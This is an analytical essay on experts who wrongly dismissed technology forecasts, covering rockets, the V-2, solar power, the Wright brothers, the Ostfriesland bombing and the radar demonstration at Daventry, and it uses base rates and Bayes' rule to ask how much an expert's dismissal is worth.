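An informed critic in 1920 could have used the equation to raise a better objection, by asking how Goddard planned to get a faster exhaust or shed weight on the way up. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 36,700 feet per second, and Goddard later estimated the exhaust speed of his early-1930s motors at over 5,000 feet per second. At an exhaust speed of 5,000, the rocket would have to weigh about 1,500 times as much at launch as it did after burning its fuel. Doubling the exhaust speed would cut the ratio to about 39. Goddard had already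 proposed a way to shed weight, using a series of rockets of decreasing size that fire one after another.

The newspaper case fails the third test because an editorial writer was not a recognized authority on physics. The case also took a long time to resolve. Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket flew 184 feet in March 1926. A Soviet probe struck the Moon in 1959, and the newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off.

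Vannevar Bush was a leading authority on military technology, having directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945, he told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land it on a chosen city was impossible and would remain so for many years. He added that "we can leave that out of our thinking".

The best rocket of the time was the German V-2, which carried a warhead of about a ton for just over 200 miles. Bush's critics were imagining a range of 3,000 miles, about 15 times as far, and the first atomic bombs weighed more than four tons. Perring (2019), a republished paper by a deputy director of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, gives the V-2's launch weight as 12.5 tons, more than two-thirds of it fuel, so the rocket weighed roughly three times as much full as empty. Travelling 3,000 miles takes a little over three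 times the V-2's top speed. With the same exhaust speed, the ratio of full to empty weight would have to rise from 3 to about 3^3.3, or nearly 40. That would leave less than 3% of the launch weight for the engine, the tanks and the bomb, which is too little for any single rocket of that kind.

American engineers also had little experience with large rockets. *U.S. Rocket Ordnance, Development and Use in World War II*, an official account, estimates that matching the V-2 from scratch in 1943 would have taken several years of intense research. Yet a 1945 report to the US air force by another adviser, the engineer Theodore von Kármán, reprinted by Gorn and von Kármán, includes a figure titled "6000-Mile Rocket". The figure shows that he took the idea seriously, but not how soon he expected anyone to build one.

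The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, less than 12 years after Bush's testimony. Engineers had solved the weight problem by stacking or clustering rockets and dropping the empty ones. The hydrogen bomb had also made accuracy less important, because a lighter warhead could destroy a city even if it landed a few miles off target. The US Air Force did not make intercontinental missiles a high priority until March 1954.

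Bush was right that nobody could build the weapon in 1945, and 12 years may count as "many". His advice to stop thinking about it was less sound, because a project that takes a decade has to start well before the weapon can be built. Historians later criticised the Truman and Eisenhower administrations for moving too slowly on missiles.

### The V-2

Two years before Bush spoke, British officials faced a harder problem because they had to judge a secret weapon from incomplete evidence. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's defence, describes the dispute. From late 1942, agents and prisoners spoke of a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. In April 1943, the government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate. The resulting estimates differed widely.

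| Estimate | Length | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Office paper, April 1943 | 95 feet | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| Sandys, May 1943 | 20 feet | 70 tons | Up to 10 tons |
| Sandys, late June 1943 | About 38 feet | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| The real V-2 | 46 feet | Nearly 13 tons | Just under 1 ton |

Even the scientists most convinced by the evidence for a German long-range rocket got its weight wrong. The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943) correctly concluded that the rocket existed and that the evidence had not been planted, but estimated its weight at 40 to 80 tons.

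Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, disputed the evidence for a German rocket at a meeting on 29 June. He doubted that the Germans would spend effort on a weapon so unwieldy and so at odds with what experts thought possible. Photographs showed rocket-like objects lying in the open without camouflage, which he took as a sign of a hoax, and he suspected that it was hiding a real weapon, possibly a flying bomb. Sandys replied that nobody would stage a hoax whose most likely result was a heavy air raid on one of their own most valuable research stations.

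Cherwell was right that the Germans had no 60-ton rocket and that they did have a flying bomb, the V-1, which reached London before the V-2. His doubt about the rocket as a use of resources was also reasonable, since the V-1 carried a similar warhead and was much quicker and cheaper to make. But an enemy may still build a weapon that is a poor investment, and in July Hitler ordered maximum production of the rocket.

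Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, writes that Cherwell called the rocket a scientific impossibility and that the argument was about the weight of the warhead, not the range. According to the official history, Cherwell's objection was narrower. In October he still expected the rocket to turn out to be a "mare's nest", something imaginary, but he was assuming that it weighed about 60 tons. He mistakenly treated an argument against a 60-ton rocket as an argument against any rocket, although the existence of a rocket of any weight is always at least as probable as the existence of one weighing 60 tons.

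The weight estimates were wrong mainly because British experts did not know the fuel. Most assumed cordite, a solid explosive, and those who considered liquids expected heavy bottles of compressed air to force them into the engine. In late August 1943, Sandys still thought that a range of 200 miles depended on a new fuel with very high energy (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*). The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. One prisoner had mentioned alcohol, but other prisoners had made many false claims.

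Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert, supplied the missing knowledge after visiting the United States that summer, where he saw pumps that fed liquid fuel into a rocket engine. Within days of his return, he had sketched a rocket with the dimensions in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. Part of this knowledge had been in print since 1936. In a report that year, reprinted alongside the New York Times editorial, Goddard wrote that he had run a motor in 1923 on petrol and liquid oxygen, both supplied by pumps.

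The ministers approved a raid on Peenemünde despite Cherwell's dismissal of the rocket. On 17 August, 597 bombers attacked the station, and 40 of them did not return. The ministers did not need to settle the argument first, because the station was worth bombing whatever the Germans were developing there. Sandys was right about the rocket but not about everything. On 7 September 1944, he announced that the flying-bomb campaign and London's suffering were over, but the first V-2 killed three people in west London the next day.

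### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that governments use in planning. The central scenario in the 2010 edition projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world passed that level around the start of 2015.

The same year, Greenpeace and a renewable energy trade group projected a higher total of more than 300 gigawatts by 2020. The actual total at the end of 2020 was above 700 gigawatts. Their projection, which critics could easily have called wishful thinking, was much closer than the agency's but still far too low.

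The agency had reasons for caution. Solar power was expensive in 2010 and relied on subsidies that governments could cut. The central scenario also included only policies that governments had adopted or announced, and the agency has long insisted that its scenarios are not forecasts. That defence is fair for any one edition but weaker for the series, because the agency repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off while actual installations kept rising.

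Part of the explanation is that solar panels become cheaper as companies make more of them. A common estimate is that the price falls by about 20% each time the total ever installed doubles:

new price = old price × 0.8^(number of doublings)

Installed solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 700 in 2020, or just over four doublings. If the price falls about 20% with each doubling, it should have dropped to around 40% of its 2010 level. Actual prices fell further. Because prices fall as sales grow, a forecaster who expects few sales will also expect high prices, which then seem to justify the sales forecast. Subsidies in a few countries broke this circle by paying for early panels, which made later ones cheap enough to sell with less subsidy.

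Some critics blame the low solar projections on the agency's origins in oil security, which may well make it easier for its staff to imagine continued reliance on fuel. But the rule about existing policies would also produce low projections, even from analysts who wanted solar to succeed. One could test these explanations by checking whether the agency was equally pessimistic about other technologies that depended on new policies.

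The solar case only partly meets the second test. Publishing a lower forecast implies disagreement with a higher one, but doesn't show that anyone examined the higher one and rejected it.

### What the mistakes have in common

Only one of the five cases comfortably passes all four tests, and its forecasters were badly wrong about the details.

| Case | Weakest test | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|
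| New York Times, 1920 | Standing of the writer | Wrong physics |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Specific claim: he was answering general hopes, not a dated forecast | A correct argument about one method, extended to all methods |
| Cherwell, 1943 | None | A reasonable argument against one description of the weapon, extended to the weapon itself |
| Bush, 1945 | Resolved outcome: "many years" has no clear end | A correct argument about existing rockets and bombs, used to stop people thinking about future ones |
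| International Energy Agency, 2010 | Rejection on record | A defensible judgement of cost and policy, repeated after both had changed |

An institution's interest does not clearly explain the error in any of these cases. It is a more plausible explanation for Steve Ballmer, the head of Microsoft, saying in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. ANZ Bluenotes attributes the remark to his vested interest, since Microsoft sold rival phone software. He may also have believed it, and we cannot determine his motive from the remark alone.

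In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided experts' mistaken dismissals of technology into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", an expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's examples included Cherwell, Bush and the scientists who had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. In a "failure of imagination", an expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not consider that a vital one may be undiscovered. Clarke put Rutherford in the second group because fission was unknown in 1933.

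The distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is useful because they call for different remedies. Someone who resists a conclusion needs to recheck the calculation, while someone who lacks a fact needs to ask what discovery would overturn the argument. But the distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because it depends on what we decide an expert ought to have known. Cherwell's error counts as a failure of imagination because he lacked a vital fact, the fuel. But Goddard had published the main idea seven years earlier, so the error also counts as a failure of nerve by people who should have read him.

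Clarke's terms also can't be used to identify mistaken sceptics before the outcome is known, so they don't explain these errors. A sceptic who turns out to be right may reason in the same way. A physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine, for example, also declines to allow for an undiscovered fact, and nobody accuses him of lacking imagination. It is more informative to ask whether an objection rules out every method or only the one being considered. The case against perpetual motion applies to every possible machine, whereas Rutherford's objection applied only to proton beams, and Bush's only to rockets and bombs like those of 1945.

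An objection to one method does not settle whether or when someone will find another. Blackett's doubts in the 1930s were about a plan to start a chain reaction in beryllium, which cannot sustain one.

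## Historical demonstrations staged for sceptical officials

Lord Cherwell and Duncan Sandys argued about a rocket that neither could examine, but in other disputes officials had the chance to see the technology at work. The US Army turned down the Wright brothers' aeroplane in 1905 without watching it fly, then bought one in 1909. The US Navy watched bombers sink a battleship in 1921 but continued to rely on battleships. Britain's Air Ministry began paying for radar research soon after a single trial in 1935.

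### The Wright brothers and the US Army

In October 1903, two months before the Wrights first flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published his doubts about flying machines in *The Independent*, an American magazine. He allowed that a future discovery might make flight possible, but he doubted that anyone could build a successful machine from existing materials. He argued that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. He also asked how a pilot could ever stop, since a machine that stays up because of its speed will fall when it slows down.

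Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but it does not rule out large aeroplanes. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so the machine with twice the load on its wings has to fly only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. A pilot also does not need to stop in the air, because the machine can land while still moving.

The army had its own reason to be cautious about flying machines. In 1896, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-driven model for about 90 seconds. Two years later the army gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man, and in late 1903 that machine fell into the Potomac River twice. The model flights had persuaded officials, but they were a poor guide to how a full-sized machine with a pilot would perform.

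On 18 January 1905, the Wrights wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, that they had made 105 flights the previous year, two of them lasting five minutes, and that their machine "lands without being wrecked". Nevin had promised to deliver the letter to the Secretary of War personally. *The First Airplane Offer* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) reports that he was away when it arrived and his staff forwarded it. The Board of Ordnance and Fortification, the army body that considered new weapons, replied that it did not pay for experiments and that the machine had apparently not reached "the stage of practical operation".

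Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter of a biography that takes the brothers' side, reprints the letters. It describes a board that was used to hearing from inventors of perpetual motion machines and kept stock paragraphs for replying to them. A letter claiming success was weak evidence, since people who had not succeeded wrote such letters too. But the Wrights had named the field near Dayton where they flew, so an officer could have gone there for the price of a train ticket and questioned witnesses.

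The brothers tried again in October, offering a machine that the army would not have to accept until it had flown at least 25 miles at 30 miles an hour. The Board asked for drawings, a price and a delivery date. When the Wrights asked what performance the army wanted, the Board answered that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until someone produced a machine that had carried an operator in level flight.

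The Wrights would not fly for officials without a signed agreement. Wilbur Wright explained to Octave Chanute, an engineer and close friend, that they had to overcome disbelief without showing so much that buyers would think the machine easy to copy (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). Chanute had warned them that foreign agents would want to see a long flight (Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). When a British military attaché asked to see a flight, the brothers offered him conversations with witnesses instead. He replied that the War Office already had plenty of descriptions. Britain declined to buy in December 1906.

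Both sides had reasonable demands, and the Wrights had already proposed a contract that would meet them. The army would buy the machine if it passed a test and owe nothing if it failed. The Board therefore can't have refused in 1905 for fear of wasting money on a machine that did not work. It may just have thought the claim too unlikely to be worth the correspondence.

In 1906 Godfrey Cabot, a Bostonian who admired the Wright brothers, showed the Board's president a bulletin reporting that they had flown 24 miles. The president said he might send someone to Dayton but never did. The following spring, the Wrights planned to fly unannounced over a naval review that President Theodore Roosevelt would attend, circle the battleships and leave. They gave up the idea after an accident damaged the propellers and a dam broke on the river where they were testing floats.

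A congressman sent Roosevelt a magazine clipping about the Wright brothers. Roosevelt's office passed it to the Secretary of War, and it went on to the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which then wrote to the brothers. They asked for $100,000, which was more than the Board had, and later agreed between themselves to accept $25,000. On 23 December 1907, the Signal Corps, the army's communications branch, invited bids for a machine that could carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles. *The Army's Specification No. 486*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reprints the condition that the army would accept a machine "only after a successful trial flight".

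Before the Wrights had given any official demonstration, the army thus agreed to the terms it had refused in 1905. The order of events suggests that it changed its position because of pressure from the White House, published reports of the flights, the brothers' negotiations in Europe and the lower price. The Wrights' payment would depend on the result of the trial.

Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans, France, on 8 August 1908. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but he banked and circled with more control than French pilots could manage. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading French sceptic, publicly admitted that he had been wrong. Orville Wright began flying at Fort Myer, Virginia, in September, and within a week he had stayed up for over an hour in front of army officers. On 17 September, a propeller broke and the crash killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

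The army did not cancel the contract. Its officers had already watched the machine fly for an hour, so the crash cast doubt on its safety but not on its ability to fly. Orville returned with an improved machine, completed the tests and sold it to the army in August 1909, four and a half years after the first letter.

### The sinking of the Ostfriesland

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the navy was America's first line of defence after the First World War, and the battleship was the navy's backbone. Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army Air Service argued that bombers had made battleships obsolete. In the summer of 1921, the army and navy tested bombs on German ships surrendered after the war, including the battleship Ostfriesland. Mitchell told his pilots that the results would determine "the whole future of our force", according to Wisconsin Veterans Museum's *The Admirals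 Wept*.

The two services negotiated rules beforehand that limited bomb size and tactics and allowed naval parties to board the ships between attacks to inspect the damage. The observers included Secretary of War John Weeks and the army's new chief of staff, General John Pershing (Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*).

Captain A. W. Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft during the tests, published a detailed account, *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, in October 1921. By his figures, the aircraft dropped 64 bombs on the Ostfriesland over two days and scored 16 direct hits, which did less damage than most people had expected. The last seven bombs weighed 2,000 pounds each. All seven missed, but three burst in the water close enough to break open the hull, and the ship sank 22 minutes after the first of the seven fell. Johnson explains that the force of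 an explosion on an open deck mostly escapes into the air, while an underwater explosion pushes against the hull.

The board that oversaw the trials acknowledged that the Ostfriesland lay at anchor with no crew to repair it, no guns firing and no fighters overhead. It also noted that the weather was good, the bombers flew low, and a line of destroyers guided them. The board still called the aeroplane "a powerful weapon of offense", because aircraft had sunk every ship they attacked with live bombs. Other naval men insisted that the Ostfriesland would have survived "practically uninjured" under war conditions, according to Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921).

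Another test gives a rough idea of how much it mattered that the Ostfriesland was anchored. Seaplanes had to find an old American battleship, the Iowa, as it zigzagged slowly off the coast, and then attack it with dummy bombs from 4,000 feet, twice the height used in the other tests. They scored 2 hits with 80 bombs, or 2.5%, against 25% on the Ostfriesland. The greater height and smaller target account for some of the difference. Johnson also calculated that 15 of the 80 bombs would have hit a ship the size of the Ostfriesland, which means many must have fallen close to the Iowa, and it was near misses that sank the Ostfriesland.

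Johnson wrote that the navy already knew from trials on another old battleship, the Indiana, that bombs could sink a ship. The sinking therefore gave an officer who had read those results almost no reason to change his mind. It should have mattered more to the many people who, by Johnson's account, had believed that aircraft could not sink a battleship.

The Joint Army and Navy Board, which advised both services, reported on 19 August, four weeks after the sinking. It concluded that the battleship was still the nation's chief defence at sea and that air services were vital additions to it, according to Dominion's *Chief Defence at Sea* (1921). The Board accepted that the bombs had beaten the ships' armour but did not change its policy position, arguing that darkness, fog and bad weather would make ships hard for aircraft to find (JFK+50's *Bombing Tests Prove Projectiles Superior* (2021)).

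No decision depended on the test's outcome, so any delay is hard to measure. The navy added many more anti-aircraft guns when it refitted its battleships, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. This was a sensible response to a real threat. The test did not lead to the navy's first aircraft carrier, because Congress had already approved the conversion in 1919.

The Second World War tested the objections under real conditions.

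| Objection in 1921 | What happened in the war |
|---|---|
| A battleship that was moving and firing back would survive | Wrong. Japanese aircraft sank the British ships Prince of Wales and Repulse at sea in December 1941, and American aircraft sank the Japanese battleship Yamato in 1945 |
| The target had no fighters to protect it | Largely borne out. None of those three ships had fighter cover when the attacks came |
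| The bombers flew unrealistically low | Largely borne out. At Midway in 1942, American heavy bombers attacked moving ships from high altitude and sank none |
| Aircraft could not find ships in darkness or bad weather | Borne out at first, but radar on aircraft weakened the objection as the war went on |

Mitchell was right that aircraft would end the battleship's dominance, but they did so mainly with torpedoes, which the 1921 tests had not included. Torpedoes did most of the damage to the Prince of Wales, the Repulse and the Yamato.

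Johnson stated his own doubts in a form that others could check. He wrote that ships more than 200 miles from shore would be fairly safe until heavy bombing planes could take off from and land on carriers. Naval planners who accepted this knew which development to watch for, which they could not have learned from an officer who said only that the ship would have survived.

### The Daventry experiment

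In 1934, the Royal Air Force staged mock raids on London. According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, well over half of the bombers reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew the routes in advance. The army was using large concrete sound mirrors to try to hear bombers coming. When Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of research at the Air Ministry, went to watch a demonstration, a passing milk cart ruined it. A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, was so alarmed by this that he wrote that Britain would lose a major war unless someone found a new method of defence.

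The ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, which began by asking whether radio waves could work as a death ray. *Tracking radar* (Bushell, 2019) traces the question to rumours that Germany had such a weapon. Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station, gave the problem to his assistant Arnold Wilkins. According to *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999), warming a pilot by 2°C would have taken about 5 gigawatts from a simple aerial. Even an aerial that concentrated the beam about 160 times would have needed around 30 megawatts, far more than any transmitter of the time could produce.

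Wilkins noticed that an aircraft would reflect some of the radio energy that reached it, and he calculated how much. Austin reconstructs the steps for a bomber with a 25-metre wingspan, 8.5 kilometres from the transmitter:

1. The transmitter uses waves 50 metres long, because a metal wing half as long as the wave acts as an efficient aerial.
2. Each ampere of current in the transmitting aerial drives about 1.5 thousandths of an ampere through the wings.
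3. The wings re-radiate this energy, producing a signal on the ground of about 15 microvolts per metre.
4. Broadcasting transmitters used about 15 amperes, which gives roughly 230 microvolts per metre.

Watson-Watt allowed generously for losses and promised about 100 microvolts per metre, which ordinary receivers could detect. He admitted he was still nervous about being wrong by a factor of ten, but thought even that would not be fatal.

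The Air Ministry's director of research asked Dowding for £10,000 to develop the idea. Penley writes that Dowding was interested but wanted a simple practical demonstration first. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, an account by the radar scientist Robert Hanbury Brown, says Tizard's committee asked for the demonstration instead. Both may have asked, since Dowding controlled the money and the committee had to judge the science.

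On 26 February 1935, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth near the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry, whose 49.8-metre wavelength happened to suit Wilkins's calculation. Wilkins and Watson-Watt waited in a field with two aerials and a receiver, adjusted to cancel the station's direct signal so that any movement on the screen should come from the aircraft. The bomber flew too far east on its first pass and nothing happened, but on the next two the trace swung rhythmically, and the engineers estimated that they could follow the aircraft for about 8 miles (IET Archives' *80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015)).

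Rowe was the only official present, so Dowding, who had to be convinced, relied on Rowe's report. Rowe was hardly a sceptic, since he had started the search for something new. A sceptic who doubted Rowe's motives might have asked for another observer. But Dowding could expect to find out soon if Rowe had exaggerated, because the next experiments would fail.

The conditions were as artificial as those off Virginia. The engineers knew when the aircraft would come and roughly where it would fly, and their equipment did not measure its distance. This mattered less because Dowding was deciding whether to spend £10,000 on research, and for that he needed to know only whether an aircraft reflected enough energy for a receiver to detect.

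The money came quickly, and by 13 May four scientists were at work on the Suffolk coast (Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*). By July they could detect aircraft at 40 miles. The government authorised a chain of coastal stations in September and £60,000 for the first five in December (Lynch, *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, 2019). The whole system eventually cost about £10 million, a thousand times the first grant. Officials committed the money in stages, so they never had to rely on the Daventry result alone to decide whether to build the system.

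Fear of Germany may have done as much as the experiment to win officials' support for radar. In March 1935, within two weeks of the test, Hermann Göring publicly revealed the existence of a new German air force (RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1935*). Watson-Watt (1945) wrote in *British Radar in WW2* that in almost any other circumstances officials would have rejected his system as inefficient, because the echo contained so tiny a fraction of the energy sent out. He added that others had considered detecting aircraft by radio and had apparently all dismissed it as impractical. He was praising his backers, but the dates are consistent with his explanation.

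In 1936, Dowding, Tizard and the air minister, Lord Swinton, came to watch the first radar station track a mock attack. The screens stayed blank until the visitors could hear the engines, and Hanbury Brown, one of the operators, thought a good sound locator would have done better (Radar Pages). The transmitter had been short of power, but it worked much better over the next few days, and Watson-Watt persuaded the head of the air force to treat the system as proved.

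The sound mirrors had also failed in front of Dowding, when noise from a milk cart interfered. Engineers could repair the radar's weak transmitter, but they could not rid the countryside of everyday noise.

### What differed between the three cases

| | Fort Myer, 1908–1909 | Ostfriesland, 1921 | Daventry, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both sides agree the test in advance? | Yes, in a contract | They agreed rules for the bombing, but not what a sinking would prove | Yes, in outline |
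| Did the audience accept the conditions as realistic? | Yes, the army had written the requirements | No | Yes, for a narrow question |
| Did the result threaten the audience's own service? | Very little | Yes, its most important ships | No, it offered the service what it lacked |
| Was a decision waiting? | Yes, a $25,000 purchase | No | Yes, a £10,000 grant |
| What did officials do? | Bought the machine | Kept the policy and added guns | Paid for research, then for stations |

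Agreeing on the test in advance makes it harder for either side to change the question afterwards. The Signal Corps had put its requirements in writing, so an officer who disliked aeroplanes could not demand a longer flight once Orville Wright had met them. Johnson complained that the public thought the 1921 tests were meant to show whether aircraft could sink ships, when the navy had planned them to study bombs and hulls. The argument over what the tests proved resembles the later one over AI test scores.

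Several of the navy's objections were sound, and officers with nothing to lose could have raised them, so its rejection of the evidence does not show that it was protecting itself. A later navy board gives more reason for suspicion. It denied that aircraft were a serious menace to battleships, partly on the basis of gunnery tests against cloth targets towed behind aeroplanes (Time's *Direct Hits*). These tests were unrealistic in a way that favoured the navy, because a towed target does not attack the ship. If the board held them to a lower standard than the bombing, that would suggest motivated reasoning.

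Radar also went against the views of some of its audience. Lynch writes that many air force leaders believed bombers would always get through and neglected the fighters that radar was meant to help. But Dowding could pay for it without giving up anything he valued.

The decisions also differed in size. Accepting Mitchell's conclusion in full would have meant giving up a fleet of battleships, and Johnson reports that the ships' critics priced them at $40 million each. By the break-even rule, officials should require much stronger evidence for that than for a £10,000 grant, whether or not they feel threatened. Mitchell might have got further by asking for something smaller, such as a second test with live bombs against a moving ship.

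Three chosen cases can suggest but not establish that these conditions help a demonstration persuade officials. The conditions were mostly present at Fort Myer and Daventry and mostly absent in 1921, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered. The army had also changed its position before it saw the Wrights fly.

All three cases are famous partly because the technology went on to succeed. A fair test would list every weapon that inventors demonstrated to the armed forces over some period, including the forgotten ones, and record the conditions of each demonstration before looking up what officials decided. It would also count the cases where officials were wrongly convinced, as the US Army was by Langley's models.

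## How often dismissed forecasts come true

People who want others to take a forecast seriously often point out that experts have been wrong before. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Experts have dismissed technology forecasts that later came true.
2. Experts are now dismissing this forecast.
3. So their dismissal should count for little.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Lord Cherwell rejected reports of a German rocket about a year before V-2s began landing on London, but one mistake doesn't show how often experts make them. The conclusion would follow if experts rejected true forecasts about as often as false ones, because a dismissal would then carry no information about whether a forecast was true. To find out whether they do, we would also have to count the forecasts they were right to reject.

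The opening post of *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion, claims more broadly that elite opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically feasible. The writer calls this an impression from reading old predictions and histories of invention, and says a systematic survey would be welcome but expensive. The writer also thinks bold forecasters were often too optimistic about dates, so an expert who dismissed the date might have been right even if the technology eventually worked.

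### The dismissals people remember

Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 forecasts and 50 of them came true. Suppose also that people remember all 50, because each makes a good story, but only about 48 of the 950 failures. Someone who knows only the remembered cases will think that about half of the dismissed forecasts came true, when only 5% did.

More generally, if *p* is the share of dismissed forecasts that came true, *r* is the share of failures that people remember, and they remember every success:

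share of remembered cases that came true = *p* / (*p* + *r* × (1 − *p*))

| Dismissed forecasts that came true | Failures that people remember | Remembered cases that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |

If half the dismissed forecasts in a collection of famous cases came true, the real rate could still be 5% or 20%, depending on how many failed forecasts people forgot, and nobody knows that number. The army board that turned down the Wright brothers also kept standard replies to inventors of perpetual motion machines, but no popular book reprints those replies to show that the board was usually right.

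One commenter in the same discussion observed that pulp magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a reader could find a story to fit almost any later invention. If enough writers guess, some will be right by luck, and later readers will single them out.

H. G. Wells is a partial exception, because someone checked a whole book of his predictions, which is a better test than picking out his best guesses. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, which summarises an article by Paul Crabtree, about 80% of the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. But that is a generous standard, and Wells is a poor guide to the average forecaster because people remember him partly for his successes.

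Sceptics can also select cases. They might list absurd predictions such as underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, both of which Odlyzko mentions in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. He agrees that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but points out that a list of failures would leave out technologies, such as wireless telephones, that did better than even their inventors and promoters expected.

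### What a dismissal is worth

Suppose 20% of a certain kind of forecast come true. Experts dismiss 90% of the false forecasts, but they also dismiss 30% of the true ones. For 1,000 forecasts, the results would be:

| | Came true | Did not come true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Experts did not dismiss it | 140 | 80 | 220 |

A dismissed forecast would have about an 8% chance of coming true (60 in 780), compared with 64% for a forecast that experts had not dismissed. By Bayes' rule, a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or one-third, so it lowers the odds that a forecast will come true from 1:4 to 1:12.

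These experts rejected 60 forecasts that came true, which would supply many examples for the argument from past mistakes. A historian who studied only successful technologies would find that experts had dismissed 30% of them. But an official who has just heard a dismissal needs to know what share of dismissed forecasts come true, which is 8%.

The argument would be much stronger against experts who reject nearly every forecast. If they dismissed 90% of false forecasts and 85% of true ones, a dismissal would lower the chance that a forecast is true only from 20% to 19%, and an official could almost ignore the dismissal.

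Some historical evidence suggests that technical experts are not much better than other people at forecasting technology. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

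That last result is relevant because dismissing a forecast usually means predicting that things will stay the same. If Wise is right, such a prediction does not deserve extra trust just because it sounds cautious. However, the predictions of change and of continuity may have been about different subjects. For example, an engineer might predict that ships would get faster and that nobody would build a rocket to the Moon. Comparing the accuracy of those two predictions would not show how well engineers tell true rocket forecasts from false ones.

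Dismissals by several experts are also stronger evidence when the experts reached their conclusions separately. If three experts independently dismiss a forecast that began with a 20% chance, and each dismissal has a likelihood ratio of one-third, the odds fall to 1 to 108, a chance of less than 1%. If the second and third experts are only repeating the first, the chance stays at about 8%. Most of the British experts who studied the V-2 in 1943 made the same mistaken assumption about its fuel, so their agreement about its weight was weaker evidence than it seemed.

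### Attempts to score forecasts

The percentages for experts in these examples are invented. Researchers have measured a related figure, the share of published forecasts that came true, and found values from 14% to 76%.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of judges rate how the forecasts had turned out. The panel gave high ratings to the forecast of widespread computer use in business and low ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

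In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took forecasts from five sources that described warfare around 2020, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army assessed the forecasts. Kott and Perconti also summarise earlier studies, including one by Fye and colleagues (2013).

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered forecasts about the economy, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the study to help it decide which forecasts to rely on. The study's 17 documents included one that turned out to contain no forecasts of its own.

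Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a study of forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and the firm Arb Research scored only their non-fiction. This reduced selection bias, since the writers did not become famous for the forecasts that Arb scored.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
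|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions about technology, 1890–1940 | The prediction had come true or was doing so | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges' average rating was at least "good" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
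| Mullins | 435 forecasts looking at least 10 years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for about 2020 | A working system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arb Research, reported by Karnofsky | 389 forecasts looking at least 30 years ahead | Scorers judged it correct, leaving out unclear cases and near misses | 44% |

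Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treated dates. Mullins allowed an error, in either direction, of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1964 that something would happen in 1984 succeeded only if it happened between 1978 and 1990. If it happened in 1975, the forecast failed, even though someone who had called it impossible would have been more wrong.

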